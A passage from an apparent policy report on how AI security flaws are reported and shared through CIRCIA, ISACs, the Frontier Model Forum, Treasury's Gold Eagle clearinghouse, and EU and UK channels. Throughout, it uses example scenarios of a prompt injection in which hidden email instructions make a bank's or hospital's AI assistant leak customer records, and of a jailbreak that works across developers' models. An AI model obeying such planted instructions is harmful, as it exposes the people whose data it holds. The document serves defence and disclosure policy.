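A separate law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, will make some reports mandatory. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and its final terms are not public.

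The proposed CIRCIA rule would require organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Most small businesses would be exempt. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

The rule would apply to incidents, not to unexploited flaws. If a bank's assistant leaked large numbers of customer records through flaw B, the bank would probably have to report the theft, but a researcher who found the flaw beforehand would have no duty to tell anyone. Flaws A and D would become reportable only after an attacker used them to cause substantial harm. A jailbreak like flaw C would rarely qualify, since it is hard to class as an incident.

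## What do sector information-sharing centers do with AI flaws?

Sector centers warn their members about threats, including attacks that involve AI, and help them defend themselves. They are well suited to sharing flaw B (the prompt injection that makes a company's assistant leak data), because other firms in the sector may use the same assistant. They can do much less about flaw C (the jailbreak that works on several developers' models), because most of their members use AI models but cannot repair them. Six leading developers have a separate agreement to exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The White House called for a national AI center in July 2025, but the government did not appear to have opened one by early December 2026.

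### How an ISAC works

Firms in the same sector exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which date from 1998, when a presidential directive encouraged each sector to set one up. Most are private, non-profit member organizations. Members usually pay an annual fee that rises with their size, which funds analysts, a secure portal and regular calls.

If a hospital found that someone had used flaw B to steal patient records, it could remove any patient information from the hidden instructions and send them to Health-ISAC, the health sector's center, along with the outside address that received the records. Analysts would ask whether other hospitals had seen the same email, remove the hospital's name if it preferred to stay anonymous, and write an alert. They might mark the alert TLP:AMBER so that members could act on it without it appearing on a public website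 where the attacker could read it. The alert could advise hospitals to block the address, search their mail for the hidden instructions and stop the assistant from sending anything outside.

*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a post by IT-ISAC, the technology sector's center, explains that ISACs exchange threat information through the National Council of ISACs. The government has established channels for sending them sensitive intelligence, and they have their own channels for sending information back. A bank or a federal agency could therefore learn of the email without the hospital contacting either one.

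ISAC alerts work best when attackers are already active, because they typically include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that members' security software can look for. Criminals exploiting flaw A (the code-execution bug in software that runs models) would leave such traces. A person using flaw C may leave only an ordinary conversation on a chatbot company's server, and could reword the prompt next time.

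An ISAC is an awkward place for an independent researcher to start, because she usually isn't a member and ISACs don't normally coordinate disclosure with vendors. She would do better to report the flaw through VINCE and let the ISACs circulate the eventual warning.

### What the centers have done about AI

ISACs send most of their alerts only to members, so outsiders see little of what they do about particular AI flaws. The clearest public description is a post from IT-ISAC, which has dedicated forums for AI-related threats. Members also often discuss these threats in its technical committee and special interest groups. But the post mostly describes attackers' use of AI and gives no example of a member reporting a flaw in a model.

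WaterISAC has passed CISA's AI playbook on to its members, and Health-ISAC's security chief has pressed for the legal protection that ANCHOR-CI lacks.

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), a division of the non-profit Center for Internet Security, serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Federal funding kept membership free until the end of September 2025, and the center has charged fees since then. According to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), state and local governments are now more responsible for their own defence, and many report fewer than five dedicated security employees. A small town with a flawed AI assistant may have nobody who can write a useful report about the flaw.

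On 3 September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced an AI Cyber Defense Pilot with OpenAI. Participating governments and infrastructure operators, including MS-ISAC members, will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems, check that they are real and decide which to fix first. The organisers will then publish guidance and lessons learned.

The pilot's findings will mostly resemble flaw D (the bug in ordinary software that an AI found), but many will be local mistakes, such as a badly configured server, that a town can fix itself. If the tool finds a new bug in a commercial product, someone still has to tell the vendor. The announcement doesn't explain who would do that or how a participant should report a flaw in OpenAI's own tool.

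### The official AI-ISAC and its private namesake

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security create an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The department was to have help from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI institute. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that it would be the first ISAC not tied to a particular sector.

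According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center would probably help AI companies exchange information and brief the government, which could then warn businesses. It was expected to cover phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. These topics include both attacks that people carry out with AI and flaws in AI itself. A center would need different members for each, because any company can use a warning about a phishing campaign, but a warning about a model has to reach its developer.

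On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, who then ran CISA's cybersecurity work and is now its acting director, told reporters that officials were considering "a couple of different options" for an AI information-sharing center in a draft memo. He knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that he wanted to avoid duplicating private groups' work and to find the right balance between government and industry leadership. He also hoped that a good design would keep companies from later building "a separate, parallel group".

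The government does not appear to have announced a launch, a budget or any members since then. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) examined progress up to 27 August:

| Status of the plan's recommendations | Number |
|---|---|
| Public administrative output completed | 7 |
| Partially implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |
| Total | 103 |

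The accompanying article doesn't mention the AI-ISAC, so it's unclear where the think tank placed it. A draft memo that nobody outside government has seen would be hard to verify.

President Trump's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage infrastructure companies to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The article doesn't mention the AI-ISAC. Ten days before the meeting, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA, the obvious agency to run an AI-ISAC, had no visible part in the task force. Experts told him that the task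 force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security without CISA.

A private organisation already uses the name. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), a press release of 22 October 2025, announced an AI-ISAC with Peter Miller as executive director. It shares premises with the International Association of Certified ISAOs, at the Center for Space Education on the Kennedy Space Center site in Florida. (An ISAO is an information sharing and analysis organisation, a looser category that need not serve one sector.)

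The private AI-ISAC describes itself as a "globally trusted platform" and advertises round-the-clock security intelligence. Its launch webinar featured two former Homeland Security officials. But the press release names no member companies or AI developers and does not explain how to report a flaw. The name and address could easily give the impression that the government set the body up under the Action Plan, though the release doesn't claim this.

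A company advised to "report it to the AI-ISAC" should know that a report to the private body doesn't notify the government and may not bring the immunity attached to Homeland Security's designated channels. The company should also check who will read the report before it sends an unpatched flaw.

### What frontier developers share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that large AI developers founded in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement by March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of earlier work with the firms' experts and lawyers to settle what they could share.

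The agreement covers matters "unique to frontier AI", meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* sets out three categories:

| Category | The Forum's examples | How the four flaws fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning | C fits directly; B fits if the weakness lies in the model |
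| Threats | Threat actors, attack vectors, cyber-threat indicators | Evidence that somebody is using B or C against members' models |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyberattacks; model autonomy | A model's skill at finding bugs like D, rather than the bug itself |

Flaw A probably falls outside the agreement, because many organisations use the same server program to run small models.

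The Forum's scope suits flaw C better than that of the 2015 sharing act, which probably doesn't cover a jailbreak that produces instructions for a poison. Forum members can treat the same jailbreak as a vulnerability, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) confirms that their exchanges cover chemical and biological dangers. The agreement can't change antitrust or export control law, though, and in June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that companies needed clear guidance on what those laws let them share. This suggests that members' lawyers are still cautious.

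*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) also recommended that channels carry only meaningful, actionable information, so that important warnings don't get lost. This would spare developers from reading hundreds of slightly different versions of one jailbreak, but it leaves each firm to judge which of its own weaknesses its competitors need to know about. Because the channel is private, a researcher who reports flaw C to one member can't see whether the other five received it.

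Governments see part of this activity. The Forum publishes public papers on risks and security practices, and many developers have voluntary channels to US agencies, including CAISI. The Forum's founding mandate also covers sharing with governments. But the 2025 agreement is between companies, and Meserole didn't tell Congress that officials could read the private channel.

Members also have no duty to notify anyone through it. In a later paper, the Frontier Model Forum treats incident reporting as a separate activity, in which a company informs a regulator or oversight body within a fixed period after something goes wrong.

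Developers may hesitate to tell the government about serious jailbreaks for fear of losing customers. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most capable models. According to the Wilson Center, it did so after Anthropic's partners had flagged jailbreaking methods that undermined the company's controls. But officials can hardly judge whether a model is safe to export if they never hear about its jailbreaks.

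The Forum's membership also limits its reach. A warning shared only within the Forum would not have reached DeepSeek, Mistral AI or X, three of the eight companies in CERT/CC's April 2025 note on two jailbreaks.

### Does AI need its own center?

IT-ISAC welcomed the Action Plan's interest in sharing but opposed a new center. It argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. An ISAC's job is to look at all the threats its members face and rank them, which is harder if a separate body handles AI. Sector centers also know how their members work. IT-ISAC added that nothing stops federal agencies from sharing any intelligence they have about AI threats now.

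Meserole similarly told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. Both organisations run existing channels and would lose some influence to a new one, but the delay since July 2025 supports their point about speed.

The argument for a new center is that the same few models are inside products in every sector, so a weakness in one can affect hospitals, banks and water companies at once, and no sector center has all of these organizations as members. CNAS also points to an attack in which AI did most of the work and people only supervised. Anthropic detected it through its own monitoring, which shows that developers can see things that neither the victims nor the government can. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, asked lawmakers for "good and quick and sensitive channels" to government, as Axios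 reported, and for ways to warn other companies.

IT-ISAC's comparison with phishing is sound for attacks that people carry out with AI. It is weaker for flaws in AI systems. A company can defend itself against phishing with its own filters and staff training, but nobody outside the developer can correct a model that the developer hosts. The four example flaws show how much this matters in practice:

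| Flaw | What existing channels can do | What a new center might add |
|---|---|---|
| A: code-execution bug in software that runs models | VINCE arranges the fix; ISACs warn users in each sector | A route to AI firms that belong to no ISAC |
| B: prompt injection that makes an assistant leak data | Sector centers warn other users of the assistant | A direct link between those users, the vendor and the model's developer |
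| C: jailbreak that works on several developers' models | The Forum can warn its six members; CERT/CC can notify others | Regular contact with developers outside the Forum |
| D: bug in ordinary software that an AI found | VINCE or Gold Eagle handles the report; ISACs pass on the patch notice | Very little |

Existing channels handle A and D well enough that neither justifies another institution. Gold Eagle, which opened five months after Andersen's update, has also taken on the bugs found by AI that an AI-ISAC might otherwise have handled.

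A new center would have more to do about Flaw C, but only if it admitted the right companies. A US government body set up to protect American infrastructure would probably not invite the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The French developer Mistral AI might hesitate to join. CERT/CC can already contact both, and did so in 2025. A new center would be faster, since its members would have agreed in advance whom to call and what to send.

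Flaw B is the best case for a new center. The hospital knows which email caused the leak, the vendor knows what the assistant can do, and the developer can test whether the same instructions work on other products built on its model. The three may belong to different information-sharing groups, or to none. A new center could bring them together, but so could an agreement between the Forum and the existing ISACs, which would probably take less time. Meserole told Congress that the Forum's channel complements the ISACs' work, but he didn't describe any procedure for getting a hospital's warning to a model developer.

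## How does the financial sector share AI threats and flaws?

Banks share AI threats mainly through FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information sharing center, and through two councils that connect the industry with its regulators and the US Treasury. These bodies could warn thousands of firms about flaw B (the prompt injection that makes a company's assistant leak data) within hours, but the bank would still have to get the assistant's vendor or the model's developer to repair it. Most of the sector's publications on AI concern attackers who use AI, and there seems to be no public case of sharing through these bodies leading to the repair of an AI flaw.

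### The bodies and what passes between them

The US government assigns a lead agency to each critical sector, and the Treasury is the one for finance. Its Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection had about 30 full-time staff, according to U.S. Treasury's *Roles and Responsibilities of the Sector Risk Management Agency* (2024).

| Body | Who belongs | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
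| FS-ISAC | More than 5,000 financial firms in 75 countries; the Treasury is also a member | Threat reports among members; government warnings to the sector |
| Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (the industry council) | Financial firms and trade associations | The industry's positions and priorities, to government |
| Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (the regulators' council) | Financial regulators, with a Treasury official in the chair | Incident reports, intelligence and policy among regulators |
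| Treasury cyber office | Treasury staff | Intelligence to firms, some of it classified; the sector's concerns to other agencies |
| Core Executive Response Group | A small group from leading firms and regulators | A shared assessment of a crisis, and help with media statements |
| Analysis and Resilience Center | Firms that run the most critical financial infrastructure | Analysis of risks that could spread through the financial system |

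FS-ISAC handles most of the technical detail. The Treasury gets information to the sector quickly mainly through FS-ISAC, and talks to it daily about operations and new technology. The industry council deals with policy, so a bank would not send it a malicious email to analyse. The response group meets in crises, but it does not tell its members what to do. If the Treasury thinks a vulnerability is especially dangerous to banks, it can ask CISA to prioritise it.

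The Treasury is a member of FS-ISAC, and as the sector's lead agency it also draws on the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, its bureau that supervises national banks. A cautious bank should therefore check whether a message will go to all members or a narrower group before it posts about a weakness of its own.

FS-ISAC has recently tried to work faster. Its *2025 Year in Review* describes two services launched that year, short security advisories and conference calls within hours of a serious incident, where members can hear directly from people involved. Valerie Abend, who became chief executive in September 2025, asked more than 200 members and partners about their concerns, and their greatest worry was the technology suppliers on which the whole sector depends. That dependence also makes flaw B a typical problem for banks. Beyond traditional finance, the U.S. Treasury now also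 offers warnings to eligible cryptocurrency and other digital asset firms, according to *Treasury Launches Cybersecurity Information Sharing Initiative for the Digital Asset Industry*.

### A prompt injection at a bank

Suppose flaw B occurs at a bank, and its AI customer assistant sends several hundred customers' records to an outside address after reading an attacker's email. The bank's security team notices the traffic, blocks the address and switches off the assistant's access to records. It then saves the email and the assistant's logs, which should show the model's version and each action the assistant took.

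The bank can warn other banks by sending FS-ISAC the attacker's email, without any customers' details. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 should protect the bank when it does this. As with the hospital's report to Health-ISAC, analysts can then alert other members, and they can hold one of the new calls if the assistant is widely used.

Some banks may not realise that a warning about an AI flaw applies to them. At a Treasury roundtable on 27 April 2026, several firms said that suppliers may adopt AI tools without telling the banks they serve, according to the U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026). A bank that doesn't know its customer-service software now contains a language model would probably file the alert without acting on it.

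The bank reports the flaw directly to the assistant's vendor, using whatever support its contract provides. The vendor can reduce the assistant's permissions for all its customers at once, which FS-ISAC can't do. The vendor may reply that the bank set up the assistant badly, but that is hard to defend if the bank learns through FS-ISAC that several other banks have the same leak.

Bankers call the model's developer a fourth party, meaning a supplier's supplier, and the bank may have no contract with it. Roundtable participants asked regulators to clarify how they expect banks to manage fourth-party and fifth-party AI risks, which are largely outside the banks' control. The bank should also name the vendor and the developer as permitted recipients of its warning. If the vendor doesn't respond, the bank can report the flaw through VINCE.

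Reports to the regulator are compulsory and separate from the others. Federal banking guidance from 2005 tells banks to notify their main federal supervisor as soon as possible when someone gains unauthorised access to sensitive customer information. A newer federal rule sets a 36-hour limit, but only for incidents that seriously disrupt a bank's operations or threaten financial stability, which a leak of several hundred records may not do. New York's rules generally require firms licensed by its financial regulator to report within 72 hours of determining that a reportable incident has occurred.

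The same federal rule requires vendors to tell affected banks about incidents that disrupt a service for four hours or more. The assistant in this case kept working while it leaked data, so the rule might not require the vendor to warn its other customers. If the bank had found the weakness in a test, before anyone stole a record, it would usually have had no incident to report.

Regulators can discuss the case with one another through their council, and the Treasury can help the bank contact other agencies. But other banks don't see a supervisor's confidential file on this one, so they will hear about the email sooner if the bank also sends it to FS-ISAC.

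### What the sector has published on AI flaws

FS-ISAC began with general guidance. FST Media describes an early set of six papers, one of which classified attacks on AI systems and mapped them to controls. By 2025, FS-ISAC also listed two papers on deepfakes, one about organisational risks and one about detection models and watermarks, and a paper on who in a financial firm should be responsible for AI (FS-ISAC, 2025). The year's review also mentions work on future AI risks and the use of AI for defence. A taxonomy of deepfakes helps banks deal with fraudsters who imitate customers' voices, but it doesn't help when a bank's own AI assistant follows an outsider's instructions.

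The center's exercises had a similar emphasis. FS-ISAC (2024) invited its Asia-Pacific members to a four-hour exercise on 10 July 2024, which imagined a government under sanctions using deepfakes to defraud banks and cause panic. In October, FS-ISAC (2024) offered members in the Americas a scenario in which deepfakes and trading algorithms were used together to undermine confidence in financial firms. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, described another FS-ISAC exercise, for firms from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, on how AI could make incidents worse.

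Anthropic's bug-finding model, Mythos, shifted the focus of the sector's information sharing in 2026. FS-ISAC's *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026), dated 19 April, warned that models could now find vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks, and that "traditional assumptions" about managing vulnerabilities no longer held. FS-ISAC made the advisory public and later issued an *Updated Sector Risk Advisory*, which draws on the experience of members with access to the most advanced models.

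Most of the update is about flaws like D, the bug that an AI found in ordinary software. FS-ISAC tells members to assume that attackers will exploit a flaw immediately and to patch within hours or days. It also recommends delaying the adoption of new open-source software and models so that others can find problems first. Banks should keep a current inventory that includes their AI providers, which would have helped the bank that didn't know it had an assistant.

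One of the twelve recommendations addresses flaw B almost exactly. FS-ISAC says the model should never hold credentials or act directly. Ordinary code should check whether each action is allowed, carry it out and record it, and a person should approve anything external, financial or destructive. The hidden email might still cause the model to request customer records, but the code would block it from posting them outside the bank, or at least require a person's approval first. FS-ISAC also wants firms to keep logs of prompts, model versions and tool calls, which is much the same information a developer needs to reproduce the flaw.

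The advisory's final recommendation is to share information about AI-enabled attacks through FS-ISAC, and to work with other banks and suppliers to "develop and test remediations prior to vulnerability disclosures". This could protect the banks involved before attackers read about a flaw, but it could leave everyone else exposed for longer if the group waits for every member to finish testing. The advisory sets no deadline for disclosure, while CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days.

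The Treasury has concentrated on common terms and controls. In *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*, the department promised six resources for February 2026, prepared by a group drawn from the industry and regulators' councils and intended particularly for small and mid-sized firms. On 19 February it released the first two, a shared AI lexicon and a risk management framework for financial firms.

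The framework contains 230 control objectives and a questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI, and firms with little AI have fewer objectives to meet, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reports that the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, co-wrote the framework. Neither document is binding, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) expects examiners, auditors and banks negotiating with suppliers to refer to them.

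Shared terms should make it easier for two banks to recognise that they have the same problem. These terms evidently didn't go far enough in covering AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, because firms at the April roundtable asked for a common taxonomy of agents two months later. The firms also wanted groups spanning several sectors to share data on AI-related cyber risks.

### What the finance exercise tested

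In September 2024, Scale AI hosted CISA's second AI exercise, which used a financial-sector scenario to test the draft AI playbook. Scale AI counted more than 90 participants from government, finance and technology, including AI developers. They talked through a multistage cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system.

CISA's page about the exercise series includes the step-by-step attack scenario from the first exercise, but not the one from the second. It also gives no findings specific to banks, so outsiders can't tell whether the participants disagreed about when to call a supervisor or how to contact a model's developer.

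The lessons went into the playbook instead, including its long incident checklist. Scale AI's conclusion was more technical: traditional security can contribute most at the outer layers, where a company connects a model to its existing data and systems. Flaw B arises there. Scale AI sells to the companies that build these systems, but FS-ISAC later gave its members similar advice.

### Has sharing led to a fix?

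Some FS-ISAC members have acted on the information they received. Two of its reports about North Koreans posing as IT workers helped one firm identify someone who had applied for 12 jobs there. Another member used FS-ISAC's fraud framework to trace and stop a series of account takeovers that had each cost clients six or seven figures. A third learned about a data breach at a supplier early enough to act before the press reported it.

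These are members' own success stories in an annual review, and none involves a flaw in an AI system. Each firm could also solve its part of the problem alone, by rejecting an applicant or tightening a control, whereas fixing flaw B, the prompt injection, requires a supplier to change its product.

FS-ISAC has a programme with Google that speeds up the investigation of members' reports of fraud and scams on Google's platforms. The programme covers misuse of Google's services, not weaknesses in its AI, but it might serve as a template. A similar agreement with the main AI developers would give a bank a direct route to the people who can test a model.

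### Why the Treasury leads Gold Eagle

Banks' fears about their payment systems helped bring the Treasury into AI policy. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that financial firms warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that advanced models could expose critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve systems through which banks pay one another. Fedwire, the best known of these, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Private alternatives lack the capacity to replace it, so a long outage could damage the whole economy.

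On 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to the Treasury to discuss Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) says they wanted to make sure that banks were taking precautions. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes the meeting as a private briefing for five of the most important banks. Smaller banks would have had to rely on warnings such as the advisory that FS-ISAC published twelve days later.

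A presidential order in June put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for bugs found by AI, now called Gold Eagle. When a congressman asked why CISA wasn't leading it, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin replied that the biggest threats involving AI were "through financial gain" and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had separate legal authority. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) also quotes Bessent saying that banks have the strongest cybersecurity departments and that other industries can learn from them.

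Mullin gave a better explanation of why banks are a target than of why the Treasury, their lead agency, should coordinate repairs. The software at risk mostly comes from companies outside finance, whose usual contacts are CISA and CERT/CC. But the Treasury already knew the banks' security chiefs and had access to their chief executives, which mattered for attracting participants to the clearinghouse. Senator Mark Warner told Bessent that relying on voluntary participation would put the banking system at risk and said he had seen a stronger draft. Bessent said the only change had been to cut the time for setting up the clearinghouse from 90 days to 30.

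### What worries banks' lawyers

A bank that reports a flaw in a public software library reveals little about itself, but if it reports that its own assistant can leak records, or that it still runs a vulnerable server, it discloses a weakness that someone reading the report could use to attack it. After Gold Eagle's launch, the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor wrote that it was unclear how companies would join, what rules would govern sharing and how the clearinghouse would protect sensitive vulnerability information. CISA has since explained how Gold Eagle connects to VINCE, but the agencies have said much less about who can read a report.

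According to the blog, banking agencies may also come to see participation, or at least attention to the clearinghouse's warnings, as part of sound risk management. Banks could then find it hard to stay out, even though the scheme is voluntary. The 2015 sharing act limits how regulators can use what a company shares, but it wouldn't stop an examiner from asking why a bank had left a server unpatched for a month after a public warning.

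Banks already distrust the government's ability to keep their secrets. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, objects in *For Examiner Eyes Only* that examiners can require "roadmaps" to a firm's cyber defences, often in more detail than they need. In SIFMA's *Financial Groups Urge Administration to Address Pattern of Data Security Lapses*, four industry groups complained to Bessent about breaches at financial regulators that exposed more than 148,000 private messages containing sensitive supervisory information. The breaches did not involve Gold Eagle, but the bank's lawyers would have to consider what happened to earlier confidential reports.

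Confidentiality rules can also prevent a bank from telling the Treasury what it knows. If an examiner identifies the weakness in the assistant, the examiner's finding is confidential supervisory information. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Bill Hagerty (2026) objected that banks may not freely share such information even with the Treasury Secretary. The bank could presumably still describe the technical flaw if it left out what the examiner had said, but separating the two requires legal advice, which takes time.

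The law firm Wiley Rein suggests in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that contract terms could protect participants where the 2015 act is uncertain. Such terms could name the agencies allowed to read a report and bar supervisors from using it. Until a bank has seen such terms, its lawyers have good reason to prefer FS-ISAC for a warning about the bank's own assistant and VINCE for a bug in someone else's product.

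### New York's letters and federal supervision

New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates many banks and insurers, published two letters on 21 May 2026. According to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026), one is narrower than the department's October 2024 AI guidance because it deals with frontier models that could make finding and exploiting vulnerabilities much faster. The other suggests defensive measures for any period of heightened threat.

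The department recommends that firms update their risk assessments and consider replacing outdated systems, according to Orrick's *NYDFS issues dual advisories on ‘frontier AI’ cybersecurity risks* (2026). Today's General Counsel's *NY Financial Regulator Issues New Cyber Threat Guidance on AI Risks* lists further advice, including handling vulnerabilities faster, mapping the suppliers a firm depends on, having people check code written by AI, and reporting incidents promptly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the letters create no new legal requirements but indicate what examiners will expect.

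The letter on frontier models is therefore most useful for flaw D. The supplier map would also help with flaw B if it shows which products contain which developer's model. Neither letter sets up a channel for reporting newly found weaknesses in AI systems.

Federal supervisors have also worked mainly through existing rules. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told the April roundtable about recent changes to the Fed's guidance on model risk, which covers how banks check and control the models they use. Participants wanted more consistency between agencies on incident reports, clearer advice on what to report, and an approach that doesn't punish firms for reporting promptly. Supervisors abroad are also relying on existing rules. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, finds that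 financial authorities are adapting their current frameworks rather than creating separate cyber rules for AI.

### How Europe and the UK compare

Article 45 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, allows financial firms to exchange threat information, such as attackers' techniques and security alerts, within trusted groups that protect confidential material. Firms must tell their regulator when they join or leave such a group. The article doesn't give them the immunity from lawsuits that the 2015 act offers in the US.

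Article 45 allows a sharing group's rules to provide for the involvement of technology suppliers, which suits AI particularly well. European banks could agree in advance to bring in the vendor of an AI assistant and the developer of its model. A US bank could include the same companies by marking each warning carefully, but it would have to remember to do so every time.

DORA also makes firms report major technology incidents to their regulator. The first report is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm learns of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one normally within another month. Whether flaw B qualifies depends on factors like the number of customers affected and the data lost. Firms may also notify regulators of a significant threat that hasn't yet caused an incident, so a bank could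 report flaw B after a test.

In the UK, the Financial Sector Cyber Collaboration Centre brings firms together to analyse threats and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. FS-ISAC listed the collaboration centre among its new partnerships in 2025, which should help warnings pass between the UK and the US. Firms and the financial authorities work on broader preparations for disruption through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. UK firms must also tell the Financial Conduct Authority anything it would reasonably expect to know, including a serious leak of customer records.

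| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing among banks | FS-ISAC, with protection under the 2015 act while it lasts | Groups formed under Article 45 of DORA, and FS-ISAC | Financial Sector Cyber Collaboration Centre, and FS-ISAC |
| Report to the regulator after a leak | As soon as possible; 36 hours for severe disruption; generally 72 hours in New York | Within 4 hours of classification as major, at most 24 hours after the firm becomes aware | Whatever the regulator would reasonably expect to know |
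| Duties on a supplier that many banks share | Warn banks about service disruptions of four hours or more | Help banks with incidents, as their contracts must require; EU supervision if designated critical | If designated critical, report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers |

The last row matters most for AI because many banks may rent the same model. In an August letter to G20 finance ministers, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international advisory body, warned that frontier AI could undermine confidence in markets, especially through "highly concentrated third-party service providers" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

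The EU and UK schemes bind a supplier directly only after the authorities designate it. The EU's first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that reaches a model through one of those clouds would benefit somewhat because supervisors could examine the cloud service, but they would have less direct influence over a developer that needed to retrain its model to resist hidden instructions. If the UK's scheme covered the vendor, it would be the most useful for flaw B, because the vendor would have to warn the other banks itself.

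Supervisors also have to consider that a shared model could become unavailable. The Financial Stability Institute's paper notes that one supplier's failure or one government's policy decision can affect firms in many countries. A bank outside the US that had built its assistant on Fable could have lost it when the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, even if nothing was wrong with the assistant.

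## What does the EU Vulnerability Database record about AI flaws?

The EU Vulnerability Database (EUVD) records an AI flaw if somebody has already published it as a vulnerability in a named product. This covers flaw A (the code-execution bug in software that runs models), flaw D (the bug an AI found in ordinary software) and some cases of flaw B (the prompt injection that makes a company's assistant leak data). Flaw C (the jailbreak that works on several developers' models) will probably never appear, because the database takes most of its entries from the CVE programme, and the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April 2025 note got no CVE identifier.

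### Legal basis and launch

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the database under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's 2022 law on cybersecurity in critical sectors. Article 12 of the directive, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and a European vulnerability database*, requires the database to describe each vulnerability, its severity and the products or services affected. The database must also list any patches or, if there are none, official advice on reducing the risk. Companies may voluntarily register publicly known vulnerabilities, even if the rest of the directive doesn't apply to them.

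The European Commission announced the launch of the EU Vulnerability Database on 13 May 2025 in *EU launches a European vulnerability database to boost its digital security* (2025). Anyone can consult the database.

Someone with an unpublished flaw should report it to a national coordinator instead of the database. Article 12 requires each member state to appoint one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) to this role. Much like CERT/CC, the team contacts the companies concerned, helps the finder and negotiates a publication date. It must follow up every report diligently and keep the finder anonymous on request. When a flaw could have a significant impact in several countries, their teams are supposed to cooperate.

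The article covers vulnerabilities in "ICT products or ICT services", and a chatbot is such a service. But the article doesn't make clear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, so the finder of flaw C could report it to her national team but couldn't be sure that the team would take the case.

A security researcher's legal protection depends on where she lives. The directive's introductory recitals encourage member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability. They also say that disclosure should not harm the person who reports a vulnerability. Recitals explain a law but don't create rights, so a researcher should check her country's rules before testing anyone's system.

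### Where the entries come from

The database's primary source is the CVE programme, according to ENISA's FAQ, which is reproduced in beSpacific's *European Union Vulnerability Database*. ENISA adds material from GitHub's advisory database, a Japanese database, software vendors and national CSIRTs. It also marks flaws that CISA lists as under attack and includes a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw.

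The home page has three views:

- Critical vulnerabilities are those with a severity score of 9 or more out of 10.
- Exploited vulnerabilities are those that attackers are reported to be using.
- EU-coordinated vulnerabilities are those that European CSIRTs handled.

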